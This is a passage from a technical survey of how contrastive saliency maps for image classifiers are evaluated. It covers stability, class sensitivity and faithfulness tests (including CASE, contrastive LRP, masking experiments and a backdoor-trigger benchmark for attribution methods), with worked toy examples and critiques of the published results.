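The best possible score is zero. Nobody can check every nearby picture, so researchers test a random sample and keep the largest change. This estimate can miss a worse case.

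Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the map by the change in the picture. This gives a local Lipschitz estimate:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

A lower score is again better, but they see no single ideal value and use the score only to compare methods. They ran 200 search trials per picture for most methods, but 40 for LIME and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from a limited number of samples) because those two are slow. They concluded that methods that alter parts of the input were less stable than gradient methods. The shorter search is unlikely to explain this, because fewer trials tend to make a method look more stable.

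In ReLU networks, the change in the map divided by the change in the input can grow without limit. The network's gradients jump at certain points, so two almost identical images on either side of a jump can have clearly different gradient maps. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the map's scores are bounded.

Both measures assume that the model's answer has hardly changed. In one example from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull-mastiff produced a very different gradient map, while the predicted probability only moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307. For a contrastive map, a tester needs to check the logit difference between the target and the foil as well as the target's probability. If the target stayed at 73% while the foil fell from 14% to 10% and another class gained those four points, the logit difference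 would grow by about 0.34, and a change in the contrastive map would be justified.

Raw scores can also make contrastive maps look more stable than they are, because these maps are usually smaller. In the toy classifier, the target's single-class map has a length of 5.0 and the contrastive map a length of 0.44. If noise changes the single-class map by 0.2 and the contrastive map by 0.1, the contrastive map has the lower maximum sensitivity, even though it has changed by 23% of its length and the single-class map by only 4%. Dividing each change by the length of the original map gives a fairer comparison.

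In Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the map that scored best on their measure of faithfulness was the least stable, with a maximum sensitivity of 1.33. A version of gradient × input had a maximum sensitivity of 1.16, and averaging it over noisy copies of the picture cut this to 0.59.

### Another training run or random seed

After retraining, the two maps come from different networks, and their scores may be on different scales. Researchers therefore often compare rankings. Spearman's rank correlation ranks all $n$ pixels in each map and uses the difference $d_i$ between pixel $i$'s two ranks. If no scores are tied, it is

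$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A score of 1 means the same order, and unrelated maps score about 0.

Top-k overlap looks only at the $k$ highest-scoring pixels, $T_k$:

$$O_k = \frac{\lvert T_k(\phi)\cap T_k(\phi')\rvert}{k}$$

Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels that two saliency maps share. Identical sets score 1, and two random sets score about $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the image. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) introduced this measure as "feature agreement" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, after practitioners told them that two explanations disagree if their top features differ. Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared pixels by the number that appear in either set. The two measures should not be compared directly, because an overlap of 50% corresponds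 to a Jaccard index of one third.

Rank correlation and top-k overlap can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a saliency map is stable. If the top 500 pixels in a 100 × 100 map swap ranks with the next 500 and the other 9,000 keep theirs, the rank correlation is still 0.998, but the top-5% overlap is zero. Someone who looks only at the brightest areas would see two unrelated maps.

Neither measure accounts for signs, which show which class the evidence favours in a contrastive map. In the toy classifier, errors of 4% were enough to change the sign of feature A's contrastive score. A tester who ranks features by absolute size could therefore find A near the top in two runs that give it opposite signs. The sign agreement formula in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) would detect this, because it counts a shared top feature only if its sign is the same in both explanations.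 It can't detect sign changes in maps from Grad-CAM or CASE, because their final ReLU removes the negative values.

A low score after retraining may come from the network or from the saliency method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separate these two sources by using one random seed for the model and another for the explanation. They vary one seed while holding the other fixed. Five runs per setting give ten pairs of explanations per prediction. They report how many pairs disagree by more than a threshold taken from artificially shuffled rankings.

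The experiments used tabular data rather than images, but the same problem could easily affect saliency maps. In one example, a classifier rejected a loan application with high confidence, but two SHAP runs on the same model shared none of their top three reasons. Across the experiments, the model's random seed generally mattered more than the explanation's seed on small datasets, and less on large ones. The ordinary distance between scores was often small enough to suggest stability even when the top features, sometimes including the first, had changed. One SHAP variant, which summarises the background data by clusters, gave more repeatable explanations, but they could differ sharply from those based on all the data.

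When comparing contrastive maps across training runs, the foil also has to stay the same. Even then, low agreement between networks is not necessarily a fault. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* leaves out agreement between models because different models often learn different features.

### Another class

The same measures can show how much a map changes with the class, except that a low score is now usually the goal. For images, a popular alternative is structural similarity (SSIM). It compares two maps $a$ and $b$ in small windows and averages the results. In each window,

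$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1, and the score can be negative if one map is bright where the other is dark.

*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* uses SSIM for both purposes. It compares each map with the map after slight noise, where a high score is good, and with the map for a randomly chosen other class, where a low score is good. The paper is about contrastive training, but its Grad-CAM results on 50 ImageNet categories show why the two numbers belong together:

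| Training | SSIM after noise | SSIM for another class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Triplet loss (another contrastive method) | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Supervised contrastive training made the maps more stable but less sensitive to class. Together, these results suggest that its maps change less whatever the cause. With ordinary training, slight noise lowered SSIM from 1 to 0.38, and a completely different class lowered it only somewhat further, to 0.20. Someone who saw only the 0.20 would call these maps class-sensitive, but noise alone produces much of the same drop.

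On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, SSIM between classes was below 0.01 for all three kinds of training. A score this low can be misleading, because Grad-CAM's ReLU can leave a map blank when nothing in the picture supports a class, and a blank map can score near zero against one with large bright areas. Testers should therefore count blank maps before treating a very low SSIM as a success.

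Measured instability depends as much on which classes are compared as on which measure is used. In the tutorial *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) correlated the pixel ranks of maps for different classes on the same image. Of the seven methods they illustrate, only Grad-CAM appeared class-sensitive, but it does much worse when the maps compared are for a network's two most likely classes.

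### The CASE overlap test

Williamson and colleagues drew 1,000 random validation pictures for each network and dataset, and kept those the network classified correctly. For each picture, they made one map for the most likely class and one for the second most likely. They computed the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the two maps.

A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test turns these overlaps into a pass or a fail. It subtracts 50% from each picture's overlap, ranks the differences by absolute value, and checks whether the negative ones have the higher ranks. A method passes if the test rejects, at $p<0.05$, the hypothesis that the median overlap is at least 50%.

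They compared CASE with Grad-CAM and four relatives. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM weight the gradients differently. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM do without gradients and measure how the class score responds when they switch off feature maps or mask the picture. The p-values on ImageNet were:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
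| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |

Only CASE passed on all four networks. Every method passed on DenseNet, but Grad-CAM failed on the other three. A p-value of 1 means that the overlaps were mostly above 50%, so a method with that value did not fail narrowly.

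Williamson and colleagues also retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with five seeds. The ranking held and every method passed each time, so the result probably didn't depend on one lucky training run. The choice of layer made far more difference. The main experiment used DenseNet's final convolution. When they instead used the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only CASE and Score-CAM passed, and the other four methods had p-values of 1.

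Williamson and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse channels. A channel is one feature map, and they count it as active if its average value over the image exceeds 0.001. DenseNet's final convolution had fewer than 20 active channels per class on average, while the layers they used in the other networks had several hundred and DenseNet's normalisation layer typically had about 1,050. They suggest that any saliency method can easily tell classes apart when each class has a few channels specific to it, but that hundreds of active channels make this harder.

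These figures are counts, however, and the layers differ greatly in size. In the standard DenseNet-201, the final convolution produces only 32 channels, while the normalisation layer receives those 32 plus 1,888 from earlier layers. An average just under 20 out of 32 would be about 60%, and 1,050 out of 1,920 is about 55%. The supposedly sparse convolution layer may therefore have as large a share of active channels as the normalisation layer.

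The size of the layer could explain the result. Its 32 channels are one sixtieth of the features the classifier uses, so a map made from them leaves out most of the evidence. Two classes might have distinct maps in this small sample even if their full maps are nearly identical. One could test this by making Grad-CAM maps from 32 randomly chosen channels of the normalisation layer. If the maps for different classes also overlap little, sparsity is not needed to explain why everything passes on DenseNet.

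### What else would pass?

If two saliency maps are random, about 5% of the pixels in one map's top 5% will also be in the other's. A method that drew a new random map for each class would therefore pass a test for low overlap between classes on every network, even though it ignores both the image and the classifier.

A map and its negative would also pass, with no overlap. This is a problem for judging contrastive methods because many of them produce such pairs automatically, as max contrast did for the groove-billed ani and the fish crow. If each of the top two classes is the other's foil, the brightest pixels in their maps cannot coincide, even in an untrained network with random weights.

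CASE has a similar advantage. Suppose that each of two classes is the other's only contrast class, and that their gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$. The remainders are $g_1-cg_2$ and $g_2-cg_1$. Both have squared length $1-c^2$, and their inner product is $c^3-c$, so their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{c^3-c}{1-c^2}=-c.$$

The more similar the two gradients are, the closer the remainders come to pointing in opposite directions. At $c=0.99$, the remainders have a cosine similarity of −0.99. In the experiment, CASE used three contrast classes from the confusion matrix, and the second most likely class may not be among them, so the remainders will follow this relation less closely. But the effect is still likely to reduce overlap most for the classes whose ordinary maps overlap.

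The equation holds for any two gradients, including ones distorted by error. If the remainder were mostly error, the two maps would show nearly the same error with opposite signs, and CASE would still pass the overlap test. The test confirms that CASE separates the maps of competing classes as intended, but it doesn't show whether the separated parts are stable or affect the network's prediction. Williamson and colleagues also measure how far the prediction drops when they remove the highlighted pixels.

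Failing the test also doesn't prove that a map is bad, because the toy classifier's two single-class maps are both correct and would fail it.

The overlaps can also be more informative than the p-values. With hundreds of pictures, a median overlap of 45% and one of 2% could both give $p<0.0001$. Score-CAM passed on ResNet, but Williamson and colleagues report that its maps in their ResNet examples often look identical for both classes or are missing. A missing map could even help a method pass. If every pixel has a score of zero, the software must choose the "top" 5% arbitrarily, and those pixels may overlap little with the ones chosen for the other class.

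### Near misses and correlated features

Top-k overlap treats a pixel right next to the correct one as a complete miss. This matters for maps that start out as coarse grids. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the last feature maps of ResNet-50 have 7 × 7 cells, so the top 5% of pixels cover about two and a half cells. If this area is a single round spot, moving it by 23 pixels reduces the overlap to 50%, and moving it by one cell, or 32 pixels, reduces it to 32%. A viewer might hardly notice the move, but it would count as a difference between classes in a class-sensitivity test and as a serious failure in a stability test.

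Two classifiers may pick different features that carry almost the same information, and an exact match would count this as disagreement. One remedy is to treat closely related features as one. In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) compares the features that six classifiers rely on when they assign several labels to the same item. For two of the five datasets, White groups features whose correlation is above 0.7 or below −0.7 and checks whether two classifiers choose the same group.

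White then tested whether classifiers disagree less about labels for which one feature dominates. The rank correlation was statistically significant on two datasets with simple matching (−0.57 and −0.55) but not on the two with grouped features (−0.19 and −0.09). The grouped datasets had only 12 and 6 usable labels, so the results neither support nor undermine the grouping.

One could compare saliency maps by grid cells or small image regions instead of single pixels. Grouping features by their correlation across a whole dataset would be riskier for contrastive maps. A spoonbill's neck and body nearly always appear together, so their features may be strongly correlated, but the neck is much more useful for telling a spoonbill from a flamingo. If the two counted as one feature, a contrastive map would look perfectly stable even when its highlighting wrongly moved from the neck to the body.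 Grouping only neighbouring pixels, in regions smaller than the parts the user cares about, avoids this problem.

### A protocol for contrastive maps

The direct test proposed earlier, of whether similar classes make contrastive maps less stable, could combine these measures as follows:

1. **Fix the foils.** For each picture, choose a target and several named foils, from close lookalikes to unrelated classes, and keep them throughout. For CASE, make the named foil the only contrast class.
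2. **Add noise without changing the answer.** Make perhaps 20 slightly noisy copies of each picture. Discard a copy if the predicted class changes or if the logit difference moves by more than a limit set in advance. Use the same copies for every saliency method, and report how many were discarded for each foil, since nearly tied classes may lose more.
3. **Compare unscaled maps.** For the original and each noisy copy, compute the target's map, the foil's map and the contrastive map, without a final ReLU where the method allows it. For each kind of map, calculate the relative change

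$$\Delta=\frac{\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}.$$

4. **Calculate the magnification.** Divide $\Delta$ for the contrastive map by the average $\Delta$ of the two single-class maps.
5. **Check what a viewer would see.** Record the top-5% overlap between the original map and each noisy one, for small regions as well as pixels. Add sign agreement, and count the maps that are blank or nearly blank.
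6. **Plot the results against class similarity.** Use the cosine similarity of the two single-class maps, and repeat the plot with the similarity of the classes' last-layer weights.

The errors in the two single-class maps mostly cancel if the magnification stays near 1 even for lookalike classes, but not if it rises as the square-root formula predicts for independent errors. For methods that use random sampling, repeating the test on unaltered images with new random seeds would show how much of the change comes from the sampling.

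The protocol also needs a test of class sensitivity that does not favour subtraction. One option is to keep the target and replace the foil, instead of swapping the two. If the new foil differs from the target in a different way than the old one did, a useful contrastive map should change more than it does under slight noise. For instance, the map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" should differ more from the map for "spoonbill rather than heron" than from its own noisy copies. Otherwise, a user cannot tell whether the neck is highlighted because it distinguishes the spoonbill from the foil or because of the noise.

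## Are contrastive maps less faithful to the model?

Published tests on images do not show that contrastive maps are less faithful in general. When researchers measure the target class's probability, contrastive maps do about as well as single-class maps, except on VGG networks, where some single-class methods do better. Contrastive maps do much better when researchers compare the target with its closest competing class. Most of these tests mask part of a picture and record how the output changes. Masking can give misleading results, especially when researchers are measuring a small difference between two classes.

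### Faithful to which output?

Most published tests measure probabilities rather than logits. The table shows how two such probabilities change when we delete a feature from the toy classifier by setting it to zero. The target's share against the foil is $e^{z_t}/(e^{z_t}+e^{z_f})$, the probability the target would have if the third class did not exist.

| Deleted feature | Target's probability | Target's share against the foil |
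|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.525 |
| A (shared) | 0.059 | 0.500 |
| B (target only) | 0.424 | 0.450 |
| C (foil only) | 0.565 | 0.599 |

As with the logits, A matters most to the target's own score and B to the comparison with the foil.

The single-class map also ranks A first, but it is not fully faithful to the probability because it gives C a score of zero, although deleting C raises the target's probability to 0.565. The weighted contrast map, (0.59, 0.30, −0.27), has the right order and signs for the probability.

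Deleting A lowers the target's probability so much only because the third class rises from 5% to 88%. If the third class had a constant logit of −3 instead of 3, deleting A would lower the target's probability from 0.525 to 0.491, and deleting B would lower it to 0.450. B would then matter more, even though the target's and foil's weights are the same. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a test based on the target's probability therefore depends partly on which other classes gain when the shared evidence is removed.

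### Keeping only the regions that support a class

Wang and Wang measured how probability was shared between the top two classes. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on five datasets whose classes look alike, and used only images in which the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. For each of the top two classes, they made an ordinary Grad-CAM map and a weighted contrastive one, both without the final ReLU.

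They then kept only the regions with positive scores and blurred the rest, which should raise the class's share if the map is right. They also did the reverse and kept only the negative regions, which should lower it. The results for the runner-up were:

| Dataset | Share before | Positive kept, ordinary | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, ordinary | Negative kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
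| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| FGVC (aircraft) | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food-101 | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flower-102 | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

On the bird photographs, keeping either the positive or the negative region of the ordinary map raised the runner-up's share to about 0.41, probably because hiding a large part of the bird removes evidence for both species and brings their shares closer to even. The rise to 0.406 is therefore poor evidence that the ordinary map found anything specific to the runner-up. The weighted map's two regions moved the share in opposite directions, to 0.776 and 0.137, as they should.

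The ordinary maps did worst on the bird dataset. On the other four datasets, keeping the maps' positive regions put the runner-up class ahead. But keeping their negative regions also raised the runner-up's share on every dataset, when it should have lowered it.

The methods differed less for the top class. On the bird photographs, its share rose from 0.710 to 0.752 with the ordinary map and to 0.845 with the weighted one. Replacing Grad-CAM with activation × gradient gave similar results for the runner-up, whose share was 0.450 with the ordinary map and 0.749 with the weighted one.

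Each mask keeps pixels based on the sign of their scores rather than keeping a fixed number, so the masks for the two kinds of map can differ in size. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from how much of the picture each method hides. Mask size is unlikely to explain all of the difference, since the two regions of a map together make up the whole picture and the weighted map did better with both.

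A second weakness is that a class's share can rise while its probability falls sharply. In the toy classifier, the logit-difference map for the foil is (−0.1, −0.3, 0.3), so masking would keep only C. The foil's share would rise from 0.475 to 0.574, but its probability would fall from 0.451 to 0.060. Weighted contrast is less prone to this problem because it also counts how A helps the foil against the third class. It would keep A, and the foil's probability would rise to 0.518.

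In the photograph of an albatross that a network mistook for a fulmar, blurring the regions with negative scores in the weighted map also raised the albatross's probability, from 22% to 84%, and cut the fulmar's from 73% to 0.2%. Blurring the regions with negative scores in the ordinary map lowered the albatross's probability.

In Wang and Wang's gradient experiment, which changed every pixel slightly, changes in the target's probability matched changes in accuracy across nine networks, but changes in its logit did not. A map that is faithful to the logit can therefore be a poor guide to what would change the classifier's answer.

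### How far does the target's probability fall?

CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, and Williamson and colleagues wanted to know whether this came at the cost of faithfulness. They removed the highest-scoring 5% of pixels from correctly classified pictures and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. The average drops were:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
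|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |

No method differed significantly from CASE on DenseNet or ResNet. CASE beat LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM on ConvNeXt but lost to LayerCAM and Score-CAM on VGG. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but its table shows that CASE beat Grad-CAM++, which had a significantly smaller drop.

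The experiment involves 20 comparisons, so we'd expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold. Dividing the threshold by 20 to correct for this leaves two significant differences, both on VGG, where CASE beats Grad-CAM++ and loses to LayerCAM.

Williamson and colleagues explain the losses on VGG much as one would expect from the toy classifier. Removing the regions that set a class apart does not always lower its probability the most. If a network spreads the evidence for a class widely, or if several classes share that evidence, hiding strongly activated common regions can lower the probability more.

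Their own overlap test offers some support. On VGG, the four methods that failed the test all produced larger drops than CASE and Grad-CAM++, the two that passed. But the differences between CASE and two of the failing methods are tiny, and the other networks don't show this pattern.

LayerCAM's lead may also have little to do with contrast. CASE extends Grad-CAM, and on VGG their drops are nearly the same, at 0.132 and 0.133. The drops for the single-class methods vary much more, from 0.102 to 0.154. LayerCAM's lead could therefore come from how it weights the gradients.

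Recording the runner-up's logit as well would help to show why LayerCAM does better. If it does better because it marks evidence the two classes share, masking the pixels it highlights should lower both logits by similar amounts. If it locates the target's own evidence more precisely, masking those pixels should shrink the gap between the logits more than masking the pixels CASE highlights.

### Masking a single patch

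Gu and colleagues tested contrastive LRP on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They found the highest-scoring pixel in each map for the correct class, covered it with a patch of 9 × 9 pixels showing the dataset's average values, and measured the drop in the activation of that class's output neuron. Elsewhere in the paper, they use this term for the score before softmax, so the figures are presumably drops in the logit:

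| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Both versions of contrastive LRP beat ordinary LRP, by 25 to 29 per cent on AlexNet and by 4 to 5 per cent on VGG16. This is a little surprising if the measured output was the logit, because that is the output ordinary LRP explains. Perhaps subtracting the second map removed prominent edges that receive high relevance for every class but contribute little to any of them.

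Guided Backpropagation had the best result on VGG16 even though it is insensitive to class. A method that finds the main object in an ImageNet photograph will usually find evidence for the correct class, whichever class the user asks about. A method can therefore score well on this test without being sensitive to class.

The test also covers very little of each map. The patch makes up about 0.16% of a 224 × 224 image, and its position depends only on the map's maximum pixel. Two maps with their maximum at the same pixel would get the same score even if they differed everywhere else. If the maximum is an error, the score reflects only that error.

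Iwana and colleagues adapted the test for their method, softmax-gradient LRP. They used VGG16, patches from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 pixels, and the softmax probability as the output. For the correct class, softmax-gradient LRP lowered the probability more than LRP and contrastive LRP did at every patch size. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, lowered it slightly more than softmax-gradient LRP did for patches of 5 × 5 pixels and larger.

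They suspected that this comparison mainly measured how well a method finds the most prominent object, so they repeated it for the class with the second-highest probability. Softmax-gradient LRP did best at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM did worse than contrastive LRP. Masking either the pixel that ordinary LRP ranked highest or a random place raised the second class's probability.

The toy classifier shows how this can happen. Deleting B, which supports only the target, raises the foil's probability from 0.451 to 0.518. Iwana and colleagues likewise infer that the maximum of the LRP map lay on the main object, even when the map was meant to explain the second class. By this measure, the pixel that ordinary LRP ranked highest for the second class was evidence against that class, which is a more serious fault than being less precise than the contrastive versions.

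Testing the runner-up class is more informative than testing the correct class because a method cannot do well by marking the same prominent object every time. It is also closer to how people use contrastive maps, which they want when a second answer is plausible. Williamson and colleagues' masking test leaves out misclassified pictures and measures only the winning class, so it may miss the situations where CASE would help most.

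All the trained networks in these masking experiments were convolutional. CASE uses convolutional feature maps, which vision transformers lack because they process an image as a sequence of patches. Williamson and colleagues say that transformers need a different attribution mechanism. They limit their claims to convolutional networks and leave transformers to future work.

### What masking does to a picture

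A masked photograph can look unlike anything in the network's training data. If masking changes the output, the hidden pixels may have been important, or the network may have responded to the grey patch. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that retraining the network on masked pictures does not solve the problem, because the test then applies to a different network from the one the map explained.

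To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set every weight of a convolutional network by hand, so they know exactly which pixels affect its output. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and names the most common colour. One version ignores unfamiliar colours, while the other responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might.

They ranked a range of attribution methods by how well the maps matched the truth, and then by three common perturbation tests. Insertion adds pixels in order of their scores, deletion removes them in that order, and sensitivity-n checks whether the scores of a random set of pixels add up to a number that tracks the effect of removing the set. The rank correlations with the true ranking were:

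| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the unpredictable network, the insertion ranking was practically unrelated to the truth. Deletion, the most similar of the three tests to the experiments above, did better, but its correlation was only 0.61 even under ideal conditions. Small differences between methods in a deletion test, such as most of those between CASE and its competitors, are therefore weak evidence of which map is more faithful.

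The fill colour can also matter. In the hand-built network, the true background is a dark grey with a value of 20 on each colour channel. Integrated gradients failed the researchers' faithfulness test with a black baseline but passed with the correct grey. Occlusion, which hides one part of the picture at a time, also became much more precise with this grey.

Wang and Wang tested whether their result depended on how they filled the hidden regions. The weighted map raised the runner-up's share on the bird photographs to 0.776 with blurring, 0.762 with black and 0.773 with the average colour, while the ordinary map left it between 0.403 and 0.410. The result held with all three fills, although they all produce unnatural pictures.

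When a test compares two classes, any shift that an unnatural patch adds equally to both logits cancels out, but even a small unequal shift can reverse the result. Suppose that deleting A from the toy classifier also raises the target's logit by 0.2 only because the patch is unnatural. The target's probability would still fall from 0.499 to 0.071, instead of to 0.059. But its share against the foil would rise from 0.525 to 0.550 instead of falling to 0.500, so A would look like evidence for the foil.

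The outline of a mask can also reveal which class it was made for. Yang and colleagues warn that a mask made for one class may carry information about that class into the altered picture. Contrastive maps could be more vulnerable to this, since their masks vary more from class to class. For example, if a mask leaves only a long, S-shaped strip of a bird photograph visible, the strip's outline might look like a flamingo's neck. Comparing each mask with one of the same shape in a different place would partly control for this.

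### Networks with a known answer

Yang and colleagues avoid most of these problems by putting known evidence into the training data. They add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training pictures and relabel those pictures with a chosen class. The trained network has a backdoor, meaning that the trigger makes it predict the chosen class, in some settings every time.

The researchers make a map for the chosen class and replace its highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean picture. If the map is faithful, the trigger disappears and the network stops predicting the chosen class. They also measure how much of the trigger the map highlights. Each altered picture combines two pictures that the network can handle, so it should be less unnatural than one with a grey patch.

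One set of experiments tested nine methods on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet images, and varied which output each method explained. Methods related to Grad-CAM usually did better when they explained the probability. Methods that average gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients, did better with the logit. Results for plain gradient methods varied by dataset, though explaining the logit helped both them and the path methods locate the trigger. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew.

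For each group of methods, Yang and colleagues compared the better output, which was the logit for plain gradients, with a contrastive output based on Wang and Wang's work. They report similar performance, particularly for integrated gradients and its relatives and for FullGrad, which adds the gradients of the network's bias terms. Their account of the other methods is inconsistent. In the discussion, they say the contrastive output did not do as well for Grad-CAM-type and plain gradient methods, but in the summary they list Grad-CAM-type methods among those with competitive results. They count FullGrad as a Grad-CAM-type method, so the summary may refer mainly to FullGrad, and Grad-CAM itself may have done worse.

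A worse result for Grad-CAM would be puzzling, because its preferred output in this benchmark is the probability, and weighted contrast gives Grad-CAM maps the same pattern as the probability does. If Yang and colleagues used weighted contrast, the two maps should have scored equally. They may have used a different contrast, or rounding errors may have affected the scores, since a network with a backdoor probably gives its answer a probability very close to 1 when the trigger is present.

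The known answer may also be wrong. Yang and colleagues measure how much of the trigger a map finds, but a trained network may rely on only part of it. In *AttributionLab*, the researchers designed a task around objects in the centre and at the edge, but a network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring those in the centre. A faithful map of such a network would miss half of the intended answer. Checking whether the prediction reverts after the replacement avoids this problem.

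The hand-built network has no such uncertainty. Its softmax turns the colour counts into probabilities, so pixels of the other colours lower the target's probability, and each relevant pixel has a known sign. DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by working backwards through the network, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed the faithfulness test when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs and failed when they included them. This error matters particularly for contrastive maps, where a wrong sign credits the evidence to the wrong class.

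Contrastive maps are most likely to go wrong when classes share evidence, and neither benchmark tests this case. A trigger is evidence for one chosen class, and in the hand-built network each colour counts towards only one class. Contrastive maps therefore have little shared evidence to remove, and both they and single-class maps should mark the decisive pixels. It is not surprising that Yang and colleagues found similar results for several methods.

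A small change to the hand-built network would provide the missing test. Suppose blue pixels counted towards both "red" and "green", and a picture had 100 blue, 12 red and 10 green pixels. The logits would be 112 for "red" and 110 for "green". A faithful single-class map for "red" should mark the blue and red pixels, while a faithful contrastive map should leave the blue pixels at zero. Any score the contrastive map gave the blue pixels would therefore measure its error on shared evidence. Researchers could then add more blue pixels and see whether the error grows.

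## Do contrastive maps match object locations and human reasons less well?

Accuracy, as used here, compares a map with something outside the model, such as a box that someone drew around an object or the words a reader would give as reasons, whereas faithfulness compares the map with the model itself. Subtracting other classes seems to help a map locate the right object when a picture contains several, but it can hurt when two similar classes are both plausible labels for the same object. On text, contrastive and ordinary maps match human reasons about equally well.

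A map can match an object's location without being faithful to the network. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map marks the water, not the boat. Wang and Wang warn that the object is not necessarily the "correct" area, because a network may rely on something unexpected, such as a person in the corner of the picture. They add that people tend to prefer maps that resemble the object, so people would also favour maps from a program that only traced outlines.

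### The pointing game

The pointing game, introduced with excitation backpropagation, is a common test of how well a map locates an object. It counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel in the map for a class lies inside the box around the object. The score is the share of hits.

Gu and colleagues found this test too easy on ImageNet, where always pointing at the centre of the picture already does surprisingly well. In their stricter version, they keep only the strongest pixels, enough to hold a set percentage of the map's energy (the sum of all its scores), and count a hit only if all the remaining pixels lie inside the box. On the 50,000 validation photographs, contrastive LRP consistently scored much better than ordinary LRP with both AlexNet and VGG16. Guided Backpropagation beat contrastive LRP on VGG16, apparently when only the very strongest pixels remained.

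Gu and colleagues conclude that subtraction removes pixels on cluttered backgrounds and on other objects. Part of the gain may simply come from contrastive LRP setting negative values to zero, which concentrates the energy in fewer pixels. Suppose a map has four pixels, with scores of 4 and 3 inside the box and 2 and 1 outside it. Keeping at least 80% of the energy takes three pixels, one of them outside the box, so the map counts as a miss. Subtracting 1 from every score leaves 3, 2, 1 and 0. The two pixels inside the box now hold 83% of the energy, so the map counts as a hit, although the pixels are still ranked in the same order. Subtracting a constant from the ordinary LRP maps would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

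Iwana and colleagues ran a similar game with VGG16, but defined energy as the share of positive pixels they kept. Their softmax-gradient LRP did best among the LRP methods. Guided Grad-CAM, which subtracts no other class, was more accurate than softmax-gradient LRP when they kept fewer than 67% of the pixels and less accurate when they kept more. Their formula seems to count pixels one by one, so if a box covers a third of a picture, a random map should score about a third. But random maps scored close to zero. That makes more sense if every pixel they kept had to be inside the box, in which case this test also favours maps with few stray pixels.

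### Several objects in one picture

Neither pointing game gives separate results for photographs with two kinds of object, where subtraction should help most. The evidence for those photographs is mainly examples. Gu and colleagues show contrastive LRP separating zebras from elephants, even in mixed herds. They say they looked at many pictures with several objects, and that the maps always differed between classes but did not always make sense.

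Iwana and colleagues show a photograph labelled "spider web" in which their map leaves out nearly all of the spider, and one labelled "banjo" in which it leaves out the guitars and a chair. A box around the web would probably contain the spider too, so leaving it out of the map would not improve the pointing game score. Their method did poorly when the object filled the whole picture.

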